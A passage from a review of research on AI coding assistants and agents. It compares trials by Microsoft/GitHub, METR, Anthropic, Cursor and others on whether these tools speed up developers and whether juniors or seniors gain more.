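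- Making routine changes quickly. In the folding task, two experts needed three or four minutes to move the recalculation into its own procedure, while four of the six novices who did so took nine minutes or more.

Others should keep their value, or gain some:

- Finding out what the system has to do. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed staff on 17 large projects and traced problems with productivity and quality to scarce domain expertise, changing or conflicting requirements, and poor communication. Faster coding would not remove any of these.
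- Checking that the parts work together. A developer who can get parts quickly will have more of them to join.
- Working out why existing code is there before changing it. Otherwise a developer could use the machine to fix symptoms faster.
- Noticing that a new requirement has made the current design unsuitable. This matters even if the machine proposed the design, and coding agents now do propose designs.

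## 2022 to 2024: code completion helped juniors most

The first trials of coding assistants tested tools that supplied small, familiar pieces of code and left the design to the developer. Most used GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and OpenAI. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot could suggest whole functions, but it did not run tests or correct its own mistakes. If experts' advantage lies partly in remembering familiar pieces of code, juniors should gain most from such a tool. They did in most of these trials, but several later studies contradict them. In one of those studies, published in *Science*, almost all the gains went to experienced programmers, according to Corvinus University.

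### The first trial

In May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale, researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT ran the first controlled trial of the tool. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports that they hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The program had to take the text of a browser's request for a page and return the text of the reply. Everyone started from the same skeleton code and could see the twelve tests their program had to pass. Faster programmers earned more, from $20 to $160.

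The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. The Copilot group first watched a one-minute video about the tool, and both groups could search the web. Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 21% to 89%.

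Copilot seemed to save more time for people with fewer years of professional coding experience. The saving shrank by roughly eight minutes with each extra year, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). There was stronger evidence that Copilot saved more time for people who programmed for more hours a day and for those aged 25 to 44, and neither group seems likely to be mostly beginners. The participants had six years' experience on average, so the trial provides little evidence about people in their first job.

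The task also suited Copilot, because programmers have written simple web servers many times and Copilot was trained on a great deal of public code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than this one.

### Field experiments at three companies

The largest of those later studies, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025; published in *Management Science* in 2026), followed developers doing their ordinary jobs. It analysed experiments that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer had run to decide whether to adopt Copilot. Its main measure of completed tasks was the number of pull requests per week.

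| Company | Dates | Developers | How the company assigned access | Rise in pull requests | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | 1,746 | To a random half, partly by team | 27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | July to Dec 2023 | 320 | To a random 61% | 18% | -19% to 55% |
| Manufacturer | Sept to Oct 2023 | 3,054 | To every team, in random order | 54% | -30% to 138% |
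| Combined | | 4,867 | | 26% | 6% to 46% |

The intervals follow from the standard errors Cui and colleagues report. The combined number of developers is smaller than the sum because they excluded some people, such as those at Microsoft who turned out not to be software developers.

The percentages estimate the effect on people who took up Copilot because of the experiment, which is harder to measure than the effect of offering it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests than those without it. The results imply that the offer raised the share using Copilot by only about 18 percentage points on average over that time. If the offer had no effect on developers who ignored it, those who responded must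 have completed about 22% more pull requests (3.9% divided by 0.18). The estimates in the table are based on the same logic, but give more weight to the weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

This method magnifies the noise along with the effect, and the data were very noisy. Microsoft developers completed fewer than one pull request a week on average, and none in most weeks. Only the Microsoft result is statistically significant by itself. Cui and colleagues weighted each experiment by its precision, so Microsoft accounts for almost two thirds of the weight in the combined figure, and the manufacturer, which had by far the most developers, accounts for about 6%.

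Accenture also started an earlier experiment in April 2023 and abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among those who remained, the estimated effect on pull requests was -39%, but the margin of error was so large that the true effect could easily have been positive. Including this experiment would reduce the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

The 26% is an increase in output, while Peng and colleagues' 55.8% is a reduction in time, so the two results are further apart than they look. Someone who needs 55.8% less time for each task can finish 126% more tasks in the same hours. But developers spend only part of their week writing code, and they may use the time they save for something else.

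### Who gained most

Only Microsoft recorded its developers' hiring dates and job levels. Cui and colleagues split these developers in three ways: by time at the company (above or below the median, which was somewhere between two and four years), by position (junior or senior), and by whether they had completed more or fewer pull requests than the median before the experiment. Pull requests rose by 33% among developers who had completed fewer and by 24% among those who had completed more. The table gives the results by time at the company and by position for pull requests, commits (smaller saved changes), and builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program).

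| Rise in | Newer employees | Longer-serving employees | Junior positions | Senior positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 39% | 13% | 40% | 7% |
| Commits | 27% | 8% | 21% | 16% |
| Builds | 35% | 9% | 29% | 13% |

The study's best-known figures, 27% to 39% and 8% to 13%, come from the first two columns. They are the ranges of the estimates across the three measures, not confidence intervals. In *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, a summary for MIT's business school, Walsh also applies them to junior and senior positions, but the ranges for those were 21% to 40% and 7% to 16%.

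None of these differences between groups was statistically significant. They all point the same way, but the three measures come from the same people and tend to rise and fall together, so they are not independent confirmations.

Newer employees are not necessarily junior developers either. Ines, the payments specialist who moved to hospital software, would count as a newer employee despite her twelve years in the profession. She might benefit from Copilot because the codebase or its programming language was new to her.

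Newer employees were also more likely to try Copilot and to keep using it. By the end of the study period, 82% of them had tried it, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff. The gap between junior and senior positions was smaller, at 79% and 74%. Because the study counted people who tried Copilot and gave up as users, it may understate how much the tool helped the longer-serving developers who kept using it.

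In their online appendix, Cui and colleagues do find statistically significant differences with a simpler comparison, between everyone who was offered Copilot and everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. On pull requests, commits and builds, the results were better for newer employees than for longer-serving ones, and better for junior positions than for senior ones. Pull requests, for example, rose by 13% in junior positions and fell by 8% in senior ones. This comparison reflects both the tool's effect and how many people used it. Low take-up could explain a smaller gain among seniors, but not the fall in their output, which may have been due to chance.

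### Why juniors might gain more

Economists had already found a similar pattern among customer support agents. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 agents at a software company that introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and those with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. In a revised version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled agents and little effect on the most experienced and skilled.

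"Generative AI at Work" proposes that the assistant picked up the habits of the best customer support agents and passed them on to everyone else. The best agents would have gained little because the suggestions told them what they already knew. Less skilled agents did begin to write more like skilled ones, which the paper calls suggestive evidence.

The same explanation fits programming plans. A completion assistant gives a junior and a senior the same code for averaging some numbers, but the senior could have written it from memory and so saves only the typing. Cui and colleagues could not test this directly because they could not see which solutions Copilot supplied. Developers who had been less productive before the experiment did accept slightly more of its suggestions (25.9% compared with 24.2%).

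Juniors might also have gained more because they used coding assistants more. *Generative AI and labour productivity*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examined CodeFuse, a coding assistant that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group introduced in September 2023. It compared programmers who used CodeFuse with similar programmers on teams that had not heard of it. Code output rose by more than 50%, but the gains were statistically significant only among junior staff. Seniors used CodeFuse less often but accepted the same share of its suggestions, so the paper concludes that it was no less useful to them. But seniors may have used it less because they had less need for it.

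Juniors may also benefit more because their work suits the tool. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024) describes a trial in Singapore's government in which coding time fell by 22% on average and by 33% for juniors. It attributes the difference largely to juniors' more repetitive tasks, such as writing tests for small pieces of code. If that is right, a senior writing the same tests might save as much time.

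Researchers can separate the effect of a developer's experience from the effect of the work they do by giving everyone the same task. Peng and colleagues did this and found weak evidence that less experienced people gained more. Google ran a similar experiment with a harder task in the summer of 2024, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). It asked 96 of its engineers to add a logging service to ten unfamiliar files, and half of the engineers used Google's own AI tools for completing and editing code. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, those with AI took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval ran from 40% less to 3% more. A 21% saving would allow about 27% more tasks in the same hours, very close to Cui and colleagues' estimate.

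Seniors at Google seemed to gain slightly more than juniors, but the difference (p = 0.71) is best read as no evidence either way. Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI could not yet close a skill gap on complex tasks. This would fit the idea that completion assistants help by supplying stock solutions, because the engineers also had to navigate unfamiliar code and follow Google's conventions. But everyone in the trial had worked at Google for at least a year, and the tools differed from Copilot, so the results are only loosely comparable with those of Peng and colleagues.

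### The arithmetic of skill compression

Suppose a junior developer completes 60 small tasks a year and a senior completes 100. A completion assistant raises the junior's output by 33%, the middle of the range for newer Microsoft employees, and the senior's by 10%, near the middle of the range for longer-serving ones. The junior now completes 79.8 tasks (60 × 1.33) and the senior 110 (100 × 1.10).

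| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's output | 60 | 79.8 |
| Senior's output | 100 | 110 |
| Senior's output divided by junior's | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| Gap between them | 40 | 30.2 |

The gap between the junior and the senior shrinks both as a ratio and in absolute terms, so this is skill compression on either measure. The senior is still well ahead, and the junior would have needed a gain of 83% to catch up.

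The ratio and the gap can also move in opposite directions. The ratio falls whenever the junior's percentage gain is larger than the senior's. The gap falls only if the junior gains more tasks, which from these starting points takes a percentage gain at least 1.67 times the senior's. The estimated gains in commits by position, 21% for juniors and 16% for seniors, are too close for that. They would take the junior from 60 tasks to 72.6 and the senior from 100 to 116, so the ratio would fall to 1.60 while the gap grew from 40 to 43.4. An employer would use the ratio to compare the cost of each task and the gap to estimate how much work it would lose by replacing a senior with a junior.

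### What a count of completed tasks leaves out

In the example, tasks are interchangeable. In practice, a junior on the hospital team might complete four pull requests in a week, each correcting the wording on a screen, while Ines completes one that stops rooms from being double-booked when the clocks change. Measured by pull requests, the junior is four times as productive. If a completion assistant helps the junior complete a fifth pull request, the gap grows, although neither developer's skill has changed.

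Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. Counting pull requests is therefore a reasonable way to compare the same developers before and after they get Copilot, as long as the tool does not change which tasks they choose or how they divide them up. It is much less suitable for comparing juniors with seniors, who do different work. Other measures have similar problems. According to Finextra's *BIS field study show AI use can boost productivity among programmers*, the Ant Group study measured productivity in lines of code, so a programmer who accepted a long solution would score higher than one who wrote a short one. The rise in builds at Microsoft and Accenture could partly reflect developers running suggested code to see whether it worked.

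Demirer told Walsh that the researchers could not judge the quality of the code because they had no access to it. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, and other signs of quality did not clearly change. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which the online retailer Alibaba randomly gave some customer support agents an AI assistant. Chats became shorter on average, and customers gave higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents improved most. The best agents' ratings fell, and more of their customers came back. The gap in ratings therefore narrowed partly because the best agents got worse.

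Pull requests also create work for reviewers, who are often seniors. In the worked example, the junior's extra 20 tasks a year would mean 20 more reviews, none of which would be included in the senior's count of completed tasks. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found a hint of this in open-source projects. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed code in more projects after Copilot arrived, while other contributors showed no clear change.

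The count also doesn't show how long people worked. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compares pull requests at the same amount of coding time, because weeks of heavy Copilot use may simply be busy weeks. Random assignment largely avoids that problem. But if Copilot led people to spend more of their week coding, their output would rise even if they got no more done per hour.

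None of these coding trials tested what juniors could do without the tool, so even a perfect measure of output would not show that they had become more skilled. In Jørgensen and colleagues' tests, seniors clearly outperformed juniors only on the two hardest tasks. A completion assistant could help juniors finish many more routine changes, narrowing the gap with seniors in pull requests, without making them better at hard tasks like those.

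## 2025 to 2026: new studies contradicted the early result

The early Copilot trials suggested that AI speeds developers up and helps juniors most. Later studies contradicted both findings. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, experienced developers took longer with AI than without it. A study published in *Science* in 2026 found that AI raised the output of senior developers but not that of beginners.

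### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial with 16 regular contributors to open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. No beginners took part, so the trial cannot show whether AI narrows the gap between juniors and seniors.

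Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the list was already fixed, developers could not look more productive by splitting a task in two. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so the study did not compare two groups that might differ in skill.

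The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for this. Almost everyone had expected the opposite result:

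| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | -39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | -38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | -24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | -20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers could tell a long task from a short one, and their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with how long the tasks took. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after weeks of using it.

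### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism, which may have led them to keep using AI even when it slowed them down. Another was that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. Two more were that the projects were large and complex and that the developers already knew them well.

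The fifth explanation was tacit knowledge. One developer said the model lacked the information that a line had to stay for the program to still work with older data. Novices in the jEdit experiment had similar difficulty with code whose purpose they could not see. The METR developers knew why their code was there but had never written much of this down for a model to read.

Within the trial, AI also slowed developers down more on types of task they had often done before, and on tasks they could complete from memory. By contrast, one developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change) thought AI had saved him three hours. This is what the research on programming plans would predict. But developers rated their familiarity only in the later part of the trial, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any single explanation.

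Critics suggested that the developers needed more practice with the tools, as only 44% had used Cursor before. However, those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. In a reply that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, a member of METR's team accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn. The team member added that if heavy use of AI had made more practised users worse at working without it, AI would appear to save them more time even if it had not improved.

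### The follow-up: developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | -18% | -38% to +9% |
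| 47 new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Both estimates favour AI, but neither is statistically significant. METR also considers them unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some refused to take part as a result. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand.

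Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, reducing the total by 24%, from 20 hours to 15.2. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious tasks by hand. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task.

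METR concluded that the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore have been too pessimistic an estimate for that developer's ordinary work.

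METR now believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says the trial is very weak evidence of the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) refers a little more confidently to "material acceleration" from recent models.

Workers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. METR suspects these figures are too high, partly because developers in its first trial had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

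Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

### Detecting AI-written code on GitHub

METR studied a few developers closely. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) examined code that about 160,000 developers, including 100,097 in the United States, had published on GitHub. GitHub does not record which code came from AI, so the researchers trained a model to detect it.

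The researchers trained the detector on pairs of human and AI code that did the same job. The human code consisted of functions (named blocks of code that do one job) in the programming language Python, mostly from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description alone. On functions it had not seen, the detector scored 0.96 on a standard measure, meaning that it would rate an AI-written function as more likely to be AI than a human-written one 96% of the time.

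Even a good detector makes mistakes, which can distort an estimate of how much code is AI-written. A preprint by Daniotti and colleagues from June 2025 gives the correction:

```
AI share = (share flagged - false alarm rate) / (detection rate - false alarm rate)
```

For example, if the detector catches 90% of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones, and flags 34% of all functions, the true AI-written share is (0.34 - 0.10) / (0.90 - 0.10), or 30%. The researchers estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024.

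To estimate AI's effect on output, the researchers compared each American developer's output across quarters in which AI wrote different shares of their code. This removes permanent differences between people, such as talent. They also adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given quarter. Suppose a developer goes from 50 commits a quarter with no AI to 55 when AI writes 29% of their functions. If developers whose use of AI stayed the same went from 50 to 52, the estimated effect of AI is the remaining three commits, an increase of about 6%.

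An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits overall. Commits rose by 6.2% for senior developers, but there was no statistically significant effect for early-career developers. Senior developers also began to use more new libraries (ready-made packages of code for tasks such as drawing charts) and to combine libraries in new ways. Early-career developers showed no measurable gain in their use of libraries, although they used AI more. AI wrote 37% of the functions of people who had just joined GitHub and 27% of those of the most experienced users.

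In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues noted that heavier use of AI by less experienced programmers would, other things being equal, narrow their productivity gap with seniors. After estimating the effect separately by experience, they concluded that AI might widen the gap instead. They suggest that seniors understand AI code faster and are better at spotting its mistakes. This is plausible, but the data show only the code developers published, not how they checked it.

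The result for beginners is also less certain than it may sound. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a press release from the lead researchers' institute, quotes Daniotti as saying "beginners hardly benefit at all". But a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ. Errors in measuring AI use also make real effects look smaller. If beginners published fewer functions, their AI use would be harder to measure, which could hide part of a gain.

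### When the users are new to agents

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), Salim Fares and Steffen Herbold tested whether skill with AI matters more than skill at the job. They worked with AKE Technologies, a small company that programs industrial robots. On two days eight weeks apart, its four robot programmers each did six tasks, such as finding planted errors or making a robot reverse its path. The programmers did half the tasks with a coding agent and half without AI. On the second day, they did new versions of the same tasks and switched which half they did with the agent.

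Overall, the agent did not make the programmers faster or improve their results. It helped only with the highly repetitive task of writing the movements between every pair of positions in a set. The programmers gave the agent every task, even trivial changes they could have made faster themselves. They also treated it as a chatbot and ignored the commands the researchers had prepared for common jobs.

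Results with the agent were better on the second day, especially in following the company's programming standards. The programmers had had eight weeks to practise, but the researchers had also changed the agent to read the robot language's manual automatically, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice. Fares and Herbold found that experience with AI mattered more for success with the agent than experience with robots, though four people are far too few to establish this. Because customers' code was confidential, the agent also had to run on a model small enough for the company's own server. A stronger model might have helped more.

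An experienced developer can therefore be a beginner with agents, and a trial may measure that inexperience along with the tool's effect. Inexperience could have made METR's first result worse, even though developers did not improve over 50 hours. It explains the *Science* study less convincingly, because the developers who used AI most in that study gained the least.

### Why the studies disagree

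METR's first trial conflicts with the early studies on whether experienced developers gain from AI at all. It is still consistent with the finding that juniors gain more than seniors, because the gap between them would shrink if AI slowed seniors down and sped juniors up. The study by Daniotti and colleagues does conflict with that finding. These two disagreements with the early studies may have different causes.

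| Study | Tools | Experienced developers | Outcome | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 to 2023 | Microsoft staff with longer service or senior positions | Pull requests, commits, builds | Yes, of developers or teams |
| METR's first trial | Chat and early agents, 2025 | Everyone | Time per task | Yes, of tasks |
| METR's follow-up | Newer agents, from August 2025 | Everyone | Time per task | Yes, but developers held tasks back |
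| Daniotti and colleagues | Any tool, up to 2024 | People with more years on GitHub | Commits, new libraries | No |

Newer tools cannot explain why the studies disagree about who gains most. The *Science* study was published in 2026, but its data end in 2024, so it covers much the same generation of tools as the early trials.

Agents may explain why METR's results improved. The ten returning developers came from a group that had been 19% slower with AI, and they now saved an estimated 18% of their time with it. However, the two confidence intervals overlap, and both the pay and the choice of tasks had changed. Larger studies also suggest that agents increase output more than completion assistants do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers and estimated that autocomplete raised commits by 40%. The total increase rose to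 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside the developer, and to 180% with agents that work on their own. According to *MIT与沃顿研究* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, the effects were larger for less active developers. That resembles the early result, although less active developers are not necessarily junior.

The title of *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) suggests that a better model may not be enough by itself to get more work done. The paper also notes that randomised field experiments compare having AI with not having it, so they do not show how much a newer model adds.

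### Familiar code

Familiarity with the codebase is the best-supported explanation for why METR's results differed from those of the early trials. Peng and colleagues gave people a new program to write, and Google's engineers worked on unfamiliar files. Both groups were faster with AI on average. At Microsoft, the estimated gains were larger for newer employees. METR's developers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down, most of all on familiar kinds of task.

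*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives a similar account of the evidence but adds that AI helps most with well-defined tasks. METR's trial offers little support for this. Its tasks were smaller than the developers' usual work and probably better defined, yet AI still slowed the developers down.

Familiarity might also help explain the *Science* result, but this is a guess. Someone with ten years on GitHub can start a project with a library they have never used. They would benefit, like a newcomer, from code they could not have written from memory, but they would be better than a newcomer at checking it. The growth in new libraries among seniors fits this idea, but the study did not measure how well anyone knew the code they were working on.

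### Time, code and finished software

METR measured time, while most of the other studies counted output. A developer who takes 19% longer on each task completes about 16% fewer tasks in the same hours, whereas Cui and colleagues estimated a 26% increase. But developers can write more code even when they finish tasks more slowly. In METR's trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the tasks to take.

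Gains also shrink between writing code and releasing software. Huxiu reports that agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern at 718 companies. After companies adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the number of completed work items showed no statistically significant rise, and the data ruled out one of more than 12%.

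The choice of measure can therefore explain part of the disagreement about how much AI helps, but it does not easily explain the disagreement about who gains most. Cui et al. and Daniotti et al. both counted commits and still reached different conclusions about who gains most.

### Different seniors, different methods

These two studies compared different kinds of people. A new employee at Microsoft had passed a job interview and had colleagues to review their code and suggest suitable work. A newcomer to GitHub might be a student who publishes a few exercises and then loses interest. AI could help the new employee finish more work without making the student publish more. Conversely, Ines is new to her hospital job but would count as a senior on GitHub if she had joined it years ago.

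The preprint defines experience as years since a person's first recorded activity on GitHub, and the main text of the *Science* article does not specify how many years make someone senior. Different definitions could explain much of the conflict, but nobody has tested this by applying both definitions to the same developers.

The methods also have different weaknesses. Cui and colleagues used random assignment, so developers' circumstances could not affect who was offered Copilot. Daniotti and colleagues followed people who chose when to use AI. A senior who starts an exciting project may use more AI and also make more commits, and the method would attribute the extra commits to the AI. The researchers checked that their detector's false alarms from before the AI tools existed did not predict output, but this does not rule out such a coincidence later. They acknowledge in their preprint that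 the design was not ideal for establishing causes.

The early result about juniors is uncertain despite random assignment, because the differences between groups in Cui and colleagues' main analysis could be due to chance. None of the studies can separate these explanations, because none first tested developers' skill and then randomly gave AI to juniors and seniors working on both familiar and unfamiliar code.

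## Planning and decomposition when an agent writes the code

Completion assistants leave planning to the developer, but coding agents can do some of it. Decomposition is one of the two habits that separate experienced programmers from beginners, so it matters who does it when an agent writes the code and whether doing it well still improves the result.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence. It covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people ran with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or the agent. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions were about details such as which files to change, what code to write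 and which commands to run.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The figures don't measure who else could have made those decisions. A developer might choose the approach because the agent would choose badly, or just because they prefer to choose.

The figures also exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Nobody steers the agent while it works then, so the human share of planning across all use is probably below 70%.

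### What experts got from each prompt

The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. The rating applied to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they could state exactly which rules a Python script had to enforce and spot the case it got wrong.

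In typical novice sessions, each prompt led to about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 600 words of output. In expert sessions, each prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Part of this gap reflects what people were working on. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

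The longest chains of actions, at about 16 per prompt, came from sessions in which the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions, so a long chain isn't always a sign that the user directed the agent well.

Sessions also ended better for people with more expertise:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
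| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% |

These rates compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, from people in the same broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Novices were also more likely to give up. Of their sessions that ran into trouble, 19% failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

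Occupation seemed to matter less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better. Anthropic concludes that success depends more on understanding the problem than on a background in coding. On that view, a hospital administrator who knows how clinics use rooms might direct an agent about as well as a programmer.

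The groups may not be this close. The model inferred people's occupations from their transcripts, which it could do for about 70% of sessions, and it assigned someone to a software job only on clear evidence. It might count a hospital programmer whose files mention rooms and patients as a health worker, and such mistakes would make the groups look more alike. People also choose their own tasks, and a lawyer who wants a script to find missing clauses in contracts is probably attempting something easier than an engineer changing a payments system.

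### One transcript, two ratings

A model used the whole transcript to classify whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. Anthropic excluded the last group, about 8% of sessions, from the analysis. Verified success also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

The weakness of this method is that a model judged expertise and success from the same transcript. The same user directions may look precise in hindsight if the session goes well, but vague if the agent keeps misunderstanding them.

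The ratings for expertise and success share some evidence. What a user asks the agent to verify counts towards expertise, and passing tests count towards success. If two people get identical working code but just one asks the agent to run the tests, only that person gets a verified success, and probably a higher expertise rating too. Anthropic has a similar concern about managers, who may have scored well because they are more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

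Novices also did worse on partial success, which does not require hard evidence, so the shared evidence can't explain the whole gap. Hindsight could still explain it. Anthropic checked some of its classifications against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code had in fact changed some. But this doesn't show that the people the model labelled experts knew more. To find that out, researchers would have to test users' knowledge before a session and check afterwards whether they kept the code.

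Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and both of its main conclusions are good for sales. It concludes that people outside software can use the tool, and that the tool benefits skilled workers instead of replacing them. This is a reason to look for the same pattern in data that somebody else analysed.

### Planning messages at Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied users of Cursor, the code editor that most of METR's developers used. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter article about the study, reports that the data covered 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations. With each additional 6.6 years of work experience, developers accepted the agent's code about 6% more often and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message before asking for code. Developers who planned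 first liked more of the agent's code.

These differences are small. If developers on average accepted half of what the agent wrote, those with 6.6 more years of experience would accept 53%. But the pattern was reversed for Cursor's autocomplete, where less experienced developers accepted more. That fits the idea that autocomplete supplies small stock solutions, which juniors lack, while using an agent requires specifying the task. In LeadDev, a trade publication, Sarkar suggests that agents may shift the work from typing code to giving instructions and evaluating the results.

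Developers can accept code that isn't good, though. In Cursor's own summary, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz offers three explanations for the pattern. Experienced developers may be more skilled with agents, more confident in judging the results, or working on tasks with clearer limits. Only greater skill would mean that they direct agents better. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, yet it seems unlikely that they specify software more precisely.

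Sarkar also found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became Cursor's default. The figure comes from comparing 24 organisations that used Cursor with only eight that did not, and it doesn't separate juniors from seniors.

### How experienced developers keep control

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied how people plan with agents in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. They watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All the developers had at least three years of professional experience, and the median was about ten.

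Eleven of the 13 developers were working on new features, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one asked the agent to polish a plan that a person had written. Two of the developers built plans of 70 and 71 steps with an agent but never let it carry out more than six at once. The median developer gave the agent 1.8 steps per prompt.

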